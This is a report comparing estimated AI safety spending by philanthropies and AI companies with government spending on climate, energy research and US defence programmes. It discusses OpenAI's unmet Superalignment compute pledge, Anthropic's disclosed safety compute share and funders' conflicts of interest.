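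The usual figure for 2019 is $40 million, from *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. 80,000 Hours averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over three years, added a guess for other donors and left out companies and governments. One large grant could change such an estimate considerably. *Timeline of AI safety* records that Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, in 2017. That grant was almost three times the forecast for the whole field that year. If 80,000 Hours included it in the average, it contributed $10 million a year, a quarter of the $40 million.

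For 2024, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counted $111.2 million, including $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and $10 million from a US government programme. Coefficient now puts its 2024 commitments at $168 million, more than the earlier estimate for all funders combined. So the apparent fivefold jump between 2024 and 2025 is largely a change in what people counted. Coefficient's figures still show very fast growth, with its giving doubling in 2025 and roughly tripling in 2026.

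Most of this growth comes from donors who were already funding the field. The bulletin's earlier edition found few large funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, who had taken up AI safety because of AI's recent prominence.

### Why company spending is hard to see

AI companies don't publish a safety budget, and working one out would be hard even with full access to their accounts. The same engineers often work on both safety and the product. A classifier that blocks requests for help with weapons reduces a severe risk, but it also protects the company from lawsuits and bad publicity. Some safety methods, such as training on human ratings, also improve the product.

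Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to write a rule for classifying companies' computing and concluded that it can't feasibly be exact. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up AI. That makes sense for limiting AI progress, but it would give a low figure for safety. A company that wants to look responsible has reason to count the same doubtful cases as safety.

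Computing is a large part of the cost of AI research, but outsiders know little about how much each developer uses. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI is the only leading developer to have directly disclosed its computing capacity over time, measured in electrical power. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory share computers with other parts of their parent companies.

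Researchers have used staff counts and publications as proxies for AI companies' spending on safety. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made a rough count of staff and suggested that the people focused on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* used a language model to sort the titles of companies' publications into safety, capabilities and other work. Its comparison between companies is weak because it used Google DeepMind's full index of papers but only the posts that OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen for their websites. Titles also do not show how much a project cost.

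### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), about six people familiar with the team's work agreed that it never received close to that much.

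The wording was ambiguous. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the final year. The team got its computing through the ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely turned down its requests for more. Tech Brew, summarising a later *New Yorker* investigation, reports that the team actually received 1 to 2 percent of the company's computing, on its oldest hardware. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned.

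Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised computing would have become a smaller share of the company's total each year, because the 20 percent applied only to computing secured by July 2023. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's computing capacity has tripled annually. At that rate, a fifth of the 2023 stock would have been less than 1 percent of the company's total three years later.

### What companies disclose now

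The most useful figure published so far is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development computing from July 13 to 20, 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A single large training run could change the share in such a short period, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety. The company plans to let outside evaluators check such figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers report how they divide their computing.

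OpenAI's latest figure, about 20 percent, is for the extra computing that safety monitoring requires. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that the company had paused some of its most advanced training and introduced new monitoring. Monitoring is safety spending in the narrow sense if it watches for AI systems that escape their controls. But it is a running cost, while the Superalignment promise was for research. The 20 percent can be read as a share of OpenAI's total computing only if the monitoring covers everything the company runs.

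In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a stricter system in which companies would log every computing job with the chip-hours it used and publish the totals by type of work. They think strong auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. That might be accurate enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, but it would be a poor way to measure the safety share, because that share is also only about 6 percent.

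### A range for company spending

An early estimate in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* put four AI companies' combined spending on safety at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The figure is the size of their safety teams multiplied by average pay, then doubled to cover overheads. It probably allows too little for computing.

Anthropic's 6 percent gives a better estimate of about $250 million for 2025, since Epoch AI calculates from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on research computing that year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's total computing costs are growing fourfold each year. If research computing grew as fast, the same share would be about $1 billion in 2026.

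Estimates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind involve more guesswork. If each spends as much on research computing as Anthropic did in 2025 and gives safety 1 percent of it, the three companies together would spend about $330 million, which is the low estimate. If both match Anthropic's projected spending for 2026 and its 6 percent share, the high estimate is about $3 billion. A few hundred safety researchers at around $500,000 each, including overheads, would add $100 million to $200 million. The total range is about $400 million to $3 billion, excluding the monitoring of products in use and spending by other developers.

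The money that companies give to outside researchers is easier to trace, and there is much less of it. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a joint fund of just over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with contributions from Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations, so counting it all as company spending would include some philanthropic money. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised $250 million worth of computing over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That would be $50 million a year, based on NVIDIA's valuation of its own product.

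### What private money cannot replace

Much of the philanthropic money comes from people and organisations with a financial interest in AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic, also invested. The funders tied to these investors, together with the OpenAI Foundation, account for about 77 percent of the money expected in 2026. This measure is broad because Moskovitz made most of his fortune from Facebook and Schmidt made his at Google, long before advanced AI became a large business. A narrower measure would include only the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is mainly its stake in OpenAI, and would put the share at about 13 percent.

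AI safety's dependence on money from AI companies and their staff will probably grow. *We're building grantmaking.ai* forecasts billions of dollars for AI safety, some of it from employees of AI companies. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. A rough model cited in Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy* estimates that people connected with Anthropic will give $27 billion to $76 billion to causes favoured by effective altruists. That estimate depends on the company's valuation and on whether the founders keep their pledges.

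Donors who hold AI shares can still fund honest research, but they have a conflict of interest because the research may lead to rules that lower the value of those shares. Some funders have tried to avoid this conflict. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that it would by default donate its equity in AI companies to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in the policies its grantees recommend. Astralis, which expects to provide about 5 percent of the 2026 total, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

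Foundations also lack legal powers. They can pay experts to test a model, but they can't require a company to hand over the model, answer questions or delay a release. An independent tester who needs a company's permission risks losing access after a critical report. A regulator that can demand documents and impose fines doesn't have that problem, although it may lack the staff to use its powers well.

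Private funding can also stop suddenly. The FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, then closed in November when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. Many grantees had to return money. The Navigation Fund announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have arrived. One organisation now supplies more than half of the field's philanthropic funding, so it would do far more damage than the collapse of FTX did if Moskovitz and Tuna changed their minds.

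Britain has published a budget for AISI that runs until March 2030, while Coefficient's grants to Redwood and Epoch AI last two and three years respectively. Governments also change their plans, though, and CAISI gets its money one year at a time.

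## How much do governments spend on climate change and the move away from fossil fuels?

Public bodies supplied roughly $760 billion of climate finance in 2024, mostly as loans and investments, according to figures in *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), from the research group Climate Policy Initiative. Governments spend far less on research, about $55 billion a year on energy and probably a few billion on climate science. Most of the other money buys technology that already works, such as solar panels, power lines and electric cars, so a climate total is a poor benchmark for an AI safety budget.

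| Layer | Latest figure | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Climate science and assessment | A few billion dollars a year (no official world total) | Satellites, measurements, climate models, assessment reports |
| Public energy research | $55 billion (2025) | Renewables, efficiency, nuclear, fossil fuels, demonstration projects |
| Deployment subsidies and tax credits | No world total; over $30 billion a year in the United States after the 2025 cuts | Support for building or buying known technology |
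| Total climate finance | $2.0 trillion (2024) | Public and private money, including loans and household purchases |

The layers overlap, so they can't be added together. For example, when a tax credit pays for part of a wind farm, the same spending may appear in both of the last two rows.

### Climate science

The smallest part of climate spending goes to research on how the climate is changing and how it will change in future. In the United States, the Global Change Research Program, which coordinates research across more than a dozen federal agencies, reported spending of between $2 billion and $3 billion a year for most of the 2010s. Much of that went to NASA satellites, whose data weather forecasters and farmers also use. The White House has since proposed deep cuts, so those figures may be a poor guide to current spending. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses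 research rather than conducting it, spends only a few million dollars a year.

Of the four layers, climate science is most like the work of an AI safety institute, because both involve measuring a danger and leaving others to reduce it.

### Energy research and the oil shock

The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, collects data on governments' energy research budgets. Its report *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026) estimates that public spending on energy research fell by 2 percent in 2025, to $55 billion. European governments spent $19 billion in 2024, over half of it on energy efficiency and nuclear technologies. China spent about the same amount. The US federal budget for energy research fell by 8 percent in 2025.

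The world total includes nuclear power and fossil fuels as well as clean energy, according to the IEA's *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets* (2026). It also includes demonstration projects wherever governments report them, according to the IEA's *A critical driver of energy progress*, and one full-scale trial plant can cost as much as many laboratory programmes combined. State-owned companies account for a large share of the Chinese figure, and the IEA has to estimate the American figure from public sources. Low-carbon research alone came to about $38.2 billion in 2023, according to the IEA.

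These budgets suggest that governments spend more on energy research when they are worried about energy. In October 1973 Arab oil exporters cut supplies to countries that supported Israel, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. Western governments founded the IEA the following year, and its budget data start then. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, member countries spent 0.1 percent of GDP on public energy research. Budgets peaked around 1980 and then fell as oil became cheap again. By the late 1990s they were about half their peak, adjusted for inflation.

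In 2015, when oil was cheap, some twenty governments pledged to double their spending on clean energy research within five years. The pledge led low-carbon budgets to start rising again in 2017, after two years of decline. GreenTech Lead's *IEA highlights steady growth in global public investment in clean energy innovation* reported that IEA members' energy research budgets rose in 2024 for the eighth year in a row, to $26.8 billion. In the IEA's later report, which uses revised European data, the world total peaks in 2023, the year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine drove up gas prices. The peak was partly due to large EU commitments to demonstration projects.

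A crisis can raise energy research budgets quickly, and a climate pledge also raised them, though more slowly. IEA members still spend only about 0.05 percent of GDP on energy research, half the share of the 1970s, although Europe has reached 0.08 percent.

Energy research is poorly suited to budgets that rise and fall with the news, because it takes decades to produce results. Governments funded early work on lithium-ion batteries in the 1970s, and the British government paid for the first patent in 1981, long before anyone could sell an electric car that used them. Governments also funded nearly all the early work on next-generation geothermal power from the 1970s to the 2010s, and private investors are only now putting in large sums. The IEA cites evaluations which found that several long-running American programmes had produced benefits worth at least three times their costs by 2015.

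### The Inflation Reduction Act

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest climate law the United States has passed, worked mainly through tax credits, most of which had no limit on their total cost. For example, the buyer of a new electric car could claim up to $7,500, so if twice as many people bought qualifying cars, the credit would cost the treasury twice as much without another vote in Congress.

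That credit went to 487,990 people in 2023 and was worth $6,709 on average, according to the second part of the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025). That comes to about $3.3 billion. In 2025 the Joint Committee on Taxation, whose staff estimate the cost of tax laws for Congress, calculated that ending the credit would save $77.8 billion over nine years, or about $8.6 billion a year.

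The estimates for all the energy credits together grew in a similar way:

| Who made the estimate | Period | Cost of the credits |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's estimators, 2022 | 2022–2031 | $271 billion |
| Joint Committee on Taxation, May 2023 | 2023–2031 | $536 billion |
| Joint Committee on Taxation, May 2023 | 2023–2033 | $663 billion |
| Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget | 2022–2031 | $736 billion |
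| Congressional Budget Office, January 2025 | 2025–2035 | $825 billion |

According to the Tax Foundation, a think tank, the Joint Committee attributed its 2023 increase partly to higher forecasts for battery and renewable energy production and partly to the Treasury Department's generous interpretation of the law. Congress had limited the credit for new cars to those assembled in North America with approved battery materials. But the Treasury let leasing companies claim a separate commercial vehicle credit without those limits and pass the saving on to drivers. The commercial credit ended up with the higher projected cost, at $104.5 billion over nine years.

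Other policies increased the cost. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which also estimates costs for Congress, raised its projection by $428 billion in 2024, the Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy* reported. CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, cited new emissions standards among the causes. Stricter exhaust rules push carmakers to sell more electric cars, many of which qualified for a credit.

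Some of the apparent growth comes from the choice of years. Reuters' *US clean energy tax subsidies to cost $825 billion over 10 years* (2025) quotes Swagel as saying the new figure was higher partly because it covered a later period. The original estimate began in 2022, before many of the credits had taken effect. Michel's *Energy Tax Subsidies Could Top $1.8 Trillion* compares estimates for the same ten years, which rose from $271 billion to $736 billion. The later estimate is 2.7 times the earlier one, slightly less than the threefold rise in the headline figures. The Cato Institute, a think tank that wanted Congress to repeal the credits, put the ten-year cost between $936 billion and $1.97 trillion.

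Some of the money spent on tax credits also goes to projects that developers would have built anyway. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) estimated that investment in wind and solar power from 2024 to 2026 would be about one-third lower without the two main credits for them.

In July 2025 Congress cut the credits sharply in a tax law known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns for lower deficits, puts the projected reduction at $496 billion over 2025 to 2034. The law ended the three credits for electric vehicles after September 30, 2025, saving about $190 billion. It ended the credit for solar panels and other renewable equipment at people's homes three months later, saving another $77 billion. New wind and solar farms can now claim the main electricity credits only if construction began before July 5, 2026 or they start producing power before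 2028.

The law left much of the support in place. Wind and solar farms that began construction before 2025 keep their older credits, which many owners have yet to collect because they can do so only once the plant is producing electricity. Nuclear and other zero-emission plants can still get the full credit if construction begins before 2033. The law also made a few subsidies more generous, including the one for reusing captured carbon, and opened the credit for manufacturing clean energy parts to producers of metallurgical coal, which steelmakers use.

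Subtracting $496 billion from $825 billion leaves about $330 billion, or a little over $30 billion a year. This figure is rough because the two estimates cover different periods and the estimators keep changing their models. For example, a Congressional Research Service study notes that in 2023 the Joint Committee expected repealing the clean electricity investment credit to save $90.5 billion, but in 2025 it expected just restricting the same credit to save $136.7 billion.

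### How the European Union labels climate spending

The EU sets a target for the share of its whole budget that should go to climate action. To check whether it has met the target, officials give each type of spending a coefficient of 0, 40 or 100 percent, a method adapted from the markers that donors use for climate aid. A €10 million project with a coefficient of 40 percent counts as €4 million of climate spending.

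The EU aimed to spend 20 percent of its 2014-2020 budget on climate action, and the European Commission reported that it had spent €216 billion, or 20.1 percent. The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) found that the reported amount was at least €72 billion too high and that the true share was around 13 percent. Farm subsidies accounted for more than 80 percent of the overstatement.

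One of the disputed items was €17.5 billion of ordinary payments to farmers. Farmers can lose part of these payments if they break certain rules, some of which protect the soil. The Commission assumed a penalty of 20 percent, treated that fifth of the money as climate-relevant and applied the 40 percent coefficient to it, so 8 percent of the payments counted as climate spending. The auditors replied that real penalties were well below 20 percent and farmers often just got a warning. They also noted that the EU's farm emissions had not fallen since 2010. In some models, those emissions would be 2.5 to 4.2 percent lower without direct payments because farmers would keep fewer cattle, though higher emissions from farms elsewhere would offset part of the reduction. Some of the money labelled as climate spending may therefore have raised emissions.

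The EU aims to spend 30 percent of its 2021 to 2027 budget on climate. In June 2026 the European Commission projected €662 billion of climate spending, or 34 percent, including the EU's pandemic recovery fund. That is about €95 billion a year, not counting what member states spend from their own budgets. If the Commission were overstating the total by the same proportion as in the previous budget, the real figure would be about €440 billion. The overstatement may well be smaller. Europe Diplomatic Magazine reports that auditors who examined the main part of the recovery fund thought €34.5 billion of the €275 billion labelled as climate spending, about an eighth, might be an overestimate.

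The next budget will be hard to compare with this one. The Commission has proposed a 35 percent target for 2028 to 2034, but it covers other environmental goals as well as climate and is a share of a budget total that excludes defence. The European Court of Auditors' *EU budget 2028-2034* (2026) warns that the figures would still be based on estimates, not actual spending. It also disputes some of the coefficients. For example, the Commission would count 100 percent of spending on cross-border energy infrastructure, while the auditors would count 40 percent.

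Any marker for AI safety spending would invite the same overstatement if a government tied it to a target.

### Helping South Africa leave coal

In a Just Energy Transition Partnership, richer countries offer money to help a country that depends on fossil fuels move to cleaner energy. South Africa agreed the first in 2021 and was initially offered $8.5 billion. Indonesia, Vietnam and Senegal later agreed their own, with headline sums of $20 billion, $15.5 billion and €2.5 billion.

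The amount pledged to South Africa depends on which donors are counted. The UK government's *12-month Just Energy Transition Partnership leaders’ update 2025* (2025) gives $10 billion from the core group of donor governments, $12.4 billion with other countries included and $13.7 billion with development banks as well. The United States withdrew in February 2025 and cancelled the rest of its pledge. According to Argus Media's *US quits S Africa energy transition partnership* (2025), that pledge had consisted of $56 million in grants and $1 billion in potential commercial investments, so grants made up only about 5 percent of it.

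Grants are a small part of the other pledges too. The investigative news site Oxpeckers found in *The status of SA's energy transition financing* that they made up 3.8 percent of the original $8.5 billion, or about $320 million. Just over half of the $8.5 billion was concessional loans, which South Africa has to repay, though on easier terms than a commercial bank would offer. Creamer Media (2026) reported in January that Germany had approved €1.07 billion in such loans for projects, compared with €125.6 million in grants.

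A pledge also passes through stages before anyone receives it. Donors first allocate money to a project or programme and pay it out later. Molelekwa (2026), in *Unprepared projects hold back climate finance*, found that by mid-2026 donors had allocated $5.8 billion, or 41 percent of the total, with large differences between them:

| Source | Pledged ($ million) | Allocated ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
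| Germany | 2,680 | 2,680 |
| World Bank | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| United Kingdom | 1,830 | 347 |
| Climate Investment Funds, coal transition plan | 2,600 | 50 |
| Spain | 2,280 | 3 |

Disbursements are harder to add up. Loans that go into the national budget to support reforms tend to move fastest, because nobody has to build anything first. Germany and France paid out such loans in 2023, according to the UK government, and the World Bank's $1 billion took the same form. Money for power lines and local grids has to wait until projects are ready. Neil Cole, who manages financing for the government's transition office, told Molelekwa, "We don't have a shortage of capital in South Africa." He said the country lacked well-prepared projects and support for preparing them. Many municipalities also have such weak finances that nobody will lend to them.

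### Total climate finance

The largest layer includes almost everyone who invests in cutting emissions or adapting to a warmer climate. Abraham and colleagues put this investment at $2.008 trillion in 2024, with a preliminary estimate of $2.06 trillion for 2025. They count new investments at their full cost, whether the money comes from a ministry, a bank or a household. They leave out guarantees, which may never lead to a payment, and the resale of existing assets.

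Private investors and households supplied more than $1.2 trillion. Households spent $333 billion, including $111 billion on electric cars and $87 billion on small solar installations. Most of the public money came from state-owned banks and companies, which provided $329 billion, nearly three-quarters of it Chinese, and from development banks, which provided about $280 billion. Governments supplied $140 billion from their budgets. Grants from all sources came to $134 billion, less than 7 percent of the world total.

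Nearly 95 percent of the money for cutting emissions went to energy, transport and buildings, where many technologies are mature and investors know how they will earn their money back. Electric cars accounted for almost 80 percent of transport finance. From 2010 to 2024, the cost of electricity from solar power fell by about 90 percent and from onshore wind by about 70 percent, and most new large renewable plants are now cheaper than new fossil fuel plants. Public money helped bring those costs down. Abraham and colleagues now want more public money to go to industry, farming and waste, where private lenders are still reluctant to lend.

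Clean energy technology already exists, so economists can estimate how much more of it the world needs to buy. In the average scenario that Abraham and colleagues use, limiting warming to 1.5°C requires $7.8 trillion a year from 2025 to 2030, about four times current spending. No one can make a similar estimate for AI safety, because no one yet knows how to make a highly capable AI system reliably safe. More money for AI safety would mostly fund the search for a method, as energy research budgets funded early work on batteries in the 1970s.

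### Public support for fossil fuels

Governments also spend heavily on fossil fuel subsidies. These exceeded $1 trillion in 2022, when the war in Ukraine pushed up energy prices and many governments shielded consumers from the increase. The IEA's estimate for 2023 was about $620 billion. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), however, put the total for 2022 at $7 trillion.

The estimates differ so much because they measure different things. The IEA measures the gap between what consumers pay for a fuel and its market price. If petrol worth 80 cents a litre sells for 50 cents, and drivers buy 10 billion litres, the subsidy is $3 billion. An oil-exporting country may never record that sum in its budget, because it loses the money by selling its own oil cheaply at home. The OECD adds up individual tax breaks and payments, including support for producers that may not change the price at the pump.

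The IMF starts with a similar price gap, which it calls an explicit subsidy and estimated at $1.3 trillion for 2022. It then adds $5.7 trillion in implicit subsidies, mainly the damage from air pollution and climate change that fuel users don't pay for, plus some forgone consumption tax. Most of the $7 trillion total is therefore untaxed damage, and its size depends on the values that economists assign to a tonne of carbon dioxide and to a life cut short by pollution.

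Only the explicit subsidies resemble a public budget, and even they include revenue that governments never collected. The IMF's broader method could in principle apply to AI too. A company that sells a risky AI system and pays nothing for the danger it creates for others would receive an implicit subsidy, but there is no accepted estimate of its size.

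## How much does the United States spend on defence and strategic research?

The US military budget for fiscal 2026 is about $1 trillion, including $210 billion for what the Pentagon calls research, development, test and evaluation. Only about $10 billion of that pays for basic or applied research. Most of the rest goes to designing, testing and upgrading particular weapons, so the $210 billion is almost as poor a benchmark for AI safety spending as total climate finance is.

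### Military budgets

The United States spent $954 billion on its military in 2025, or 3.1 percent of its GDP, according to SIPRI (2026), a research institute in Stockholm. This was a third of world military spending, which rose for the eleventh year in a row to $2,887 billion, or 2.5 percent of world GDP. China spent an estimated $336 billion. American spending fell by 7.5 percent after inflation, mainly because Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine that year. SIPRI counts such aid as spending by the donor.

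American budget papers give higher figures. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists $1,009.1 billion for fiscal 2026 and a request of $1,450 billion for fiscal 2027, an increase of 44 percent. The Pentagon rounds the request up to $1.5 trillion in *$1.5 Trillion Budget Request Prioritizes Service Members, Modernization*.

Congress may never approve about a quarter of that request. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) splits the request into $1.1 trillion of discretionary money, which Congress provides in its annual spending laws, and $350 billion of mandatory money. The White House wants Congress to pass the $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. Congress had passed neither part by late November 2026. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion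 reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

Part of the jump to $1 trillion in 2026 comes from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 reconciliation law that also cut the clean energy credits. The act gave defence $156.2 billion, and the Pentagon counted $113.3 billion of it towards its 2026 request. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*, the $156.2 billion is legally money for fiscal 2025, and the Pentagon has until the end of fiscal 2029 to commit it.

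Senators from both parties on the Appropriations Committee write the annual defence bill. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the White House for requesting $43.4 billion for multi-year munitions contracts as a one-time payment, calling this "at best, a contradiction in terms". The committee also found that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after receiving it.

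The committee's bill provides $1,072.7 billion. A summary, *Defense, 2027*, says that nearly $69 billion of this is for items the White House had wanted to fund through reconciliation. The total almost exactly matches the White House's request for the same accounts, so the committee must have cut other items by about as much as it added.

### How much of the research budget is science

The Pentagon classifies its research spending by how close the work is to a finished weapon. Basic research is done to gain knowledge without a specific product in mind, and applied research is the use of that knowledge for a military need. Advanced technology development involves building hardware to show that an idea can work. The later categories cover prototypes, full development of a chosen system and upgrades to systems already in service.

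The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) gives these amounts, including the Pentagon's plan for spending its reconciliation money:

| Type of work | Fiscal 2026 ($ billion) | Share of 2026 total | Requested for 2027 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 2.4 | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Applied research | 7.9 | 3.8% | 6.1 |
| Advanced technology development | 17.5 | 8.3% | 17.4 |
| Component development and prototypes | 42.4 | 20.1% | 103.8 |
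| System development and demonstration | 36.5 | 17.3% | 48.3 |
| Upgrades to systems in service | 69.0 | 32.8% | 132.8 |
| Management, including test ranges | 12.0 | 5.7% | 13.6 |
| Software pilot programmes | 1.6 | 0.8% | 2.0 |
| Golden Dome missile defence fund | 21.1 | 10.0% | 17.5 |
| **Total** | **210.4** | **100%** | **343.7** |

Basic and applied research together make up 4.9 percent of the 2026 total. If science is defined more broadly to include advanced technology development, the share is 13 percent.

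The 2027 request would raise the total by 63 percent while cutting basic research by 11 percent and applied research by 23 percent. Much of the increase isn't for research in the ordinary sense. One item, support for military suppliers, would grow from $11.3 billion to $41.8 billion, about an eighth of the whole request. The table lists it under upgrades to systems in service. Pentagon officials also want tens of billions more for drones, mostly through reconciliation, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Details Massive Drone, Industrial Base Investment In FY ‘27* (2026).

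If reconciliation fails, the research request would shrink by $124.9 billion, more than a third. Basic and applied research would lose nothing, because the White House requested all their money through the annual bill. Total American military research funding could therefore rise or fall sharply without any change in basic or applied research.

Classified programmes account for $37.2 billion of the 2026 total, about 18 percent. The public tables show little about them beyond their stage of development.

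### DARPA

DARPA, the military's agency for high-risk research, has $4.8 billion for fiscal 2026 and requested $5.0 billion for 2027. That is about 2 percent of the Pentagon's research and testing budget. But DARPA spends a much larger share of its budget on early research than the rest of the Pentagon does. Just over half its 2026 money is for basic and applied research, and it funds about a quarter of the Pentagon's applied research. DARPA also gets $698 million from the Golden Dome fund in 2026, on top of the $4.8 billion.

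President Eisenhower's administration created DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. The agency has few laboratories or permanent research staff. Programme managers join for a few years, choose a problem, pay universities and companies to work on it and stop projects that fail. Britain modelled ARIA, which runs the Safeguarded AI programme, on DARPA.

DARPA's total budget is a better comparison for AI safety spending than the Pentagon's research total, because DARPA mostly funds research whose outcome is uncertain. But its budget covers dozens of unrelated subjects, from biology to microchips, and AI safety grants are only a small part of it.

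### Golden Dome

People often cite three current programmes as examples of how much the federal government can spend on a technical priority. Some of the spending figures are firmer than others.

| Programme | Money for one year | Total cost | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Dome | $21.1 billion (2026) | $185 billion to $1.2 trillion | Congress has provided the 2026 money; the total is in dispute |
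| National Nuclear Security Administration | About $25 billion (2026) | None, because the agency is permanent | Congress provides the money each year |
| Genesis Mission | No agreed annual figure | Over $5 billion committed | Agencies' commitments, not one appropriation |

Golden Dome is a planned network of sensors and interceptors, some in orbit, to defend the United States against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. In May 2025 President Trump said it would cost $175 billion and take three years. The programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, has since raised the estimate to $185 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*.

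The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimate is more than six times as high, at about $1.2 trillion in 2026 dollars to develop, deploy and operate such a system for 20 years. Just over $1 trillion of that is for acquiring the system. Interceptors in space account for about 60 percent of the total, because each one in low orbit is within reach of any one launch site for only a few minutes at a time, so keeping that site covered takes a large number of them.

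CBO priced a system of its own design because most of the real plan is secret, and it called the estimate "one illustrative approach" (AP, 2026). According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, CBO said the gap may exist because the Pentagon is planning a smaller system or expects other military accounts to pay for parts of it, such as the interceptor missiles. Guetlein says that outside estimates rest on wrong assumptions about the design.

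The interceptors in space explain most of the difference. Without them, CBO's estimate falls to $448 billion (Defense One, 2026), still more than twice Guetlein's figure. Guetlein has told lawmakers that interceptors designed to hit missiles soon after launch will not go into production if they prove unaffordable. So the administration may meet its cost estimate only if it gives up one of the most ambitious parts of the plan.

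The 2025 reconciliation law gave the Golden Dome missile-defence programme nearly $25 billion, and the Pentagon's research tables list $21.1 billion in the programme's fund for fiscal 2026. For 2027 the White House requested $17.5 billion, all but $398 million of it through reconciliation. The Senate committee would instead add $9.4 billion to that $398 million in the annual bill, for a total of about $9.8 billion, a little over half the request. The committee also wants an independent cost estimate within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

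Guetlein warned in August that the dispute over funding put the programme at risk. His deputy, Marcia Holmes, was less concerned in November because the programme had already committed all the money it had received, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The Pentagon aims to have a first working version by summer 2028 and to complete the programme in 2035. Spending $185 billion over those ten years would average about $18 billion a year. CBO's estimate averages $60 billion a year over 20 years.

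### Nuclear weapons

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, designs, builds and maintains American nuclear warheads. The military pays separately for the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. NNSA has about $25 billion for fiscal 2026, including about $20 billion for weapons. Most of the rest covers reactors for warships and efforts to stop nuclear materials from spreading.

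Spending on nuclear warheads recurs every year with no planned end, because warheads age and the country needs skilled people and working factories for as long as it keeps them. Any total therefore depends on how many years are counted. The Congressional Budget Office projected in 2025 that the whole nuclear force, including the weapons laboratories and the military's submarines, missiles and bombers, would cost $946 billion over the ten years to 2034.

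Individual nuclear projects do have total cost estimates, which tend to rise. The Arms Control Association's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* puts the cost of the Columbia-class submarine programme nearly 16 percent above the $126.4 billion estimated two years earlier, or roughly $146 billion. The United States allocated $9.9 billion to the programme in 2025, according to SIPRI.

Two parts of NNSA's work resemble AI safety more than the rest. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, so its weapons laboratories had to find other ways to judge whether old warheads were safe and would work. They built some of the world's fastest supercomputers and combined simulations with small experiments. Researchers face a similar difficulty when they try to predict how an AI model will behave in a situation they can't safely create, though nuclear physicists have a much better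 theory to work from.

NNSA also spends more than $2 billion a year, less than a tenth of its budget, on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, for example by securing or removing material that could fuel a bomb. Like AI safety spending, that money is meant to prevent harm, so it is a much fairer comparison than the cost of a submarine.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The Department of Energy is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a shared platform, where AI systems can help researchers form hypotheses, design experiments and analyse results. The administration wants to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years.

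In July 2026, as Kovac reported, federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to the mission. This is the least firm of the three programmes' figures, because an executive order cannot provide money and an agency's commitment can include research that Congress was already funding. Converting the $5 billion to an annual figure would require guessing how many years it covers, and the result would not appear in any budget.

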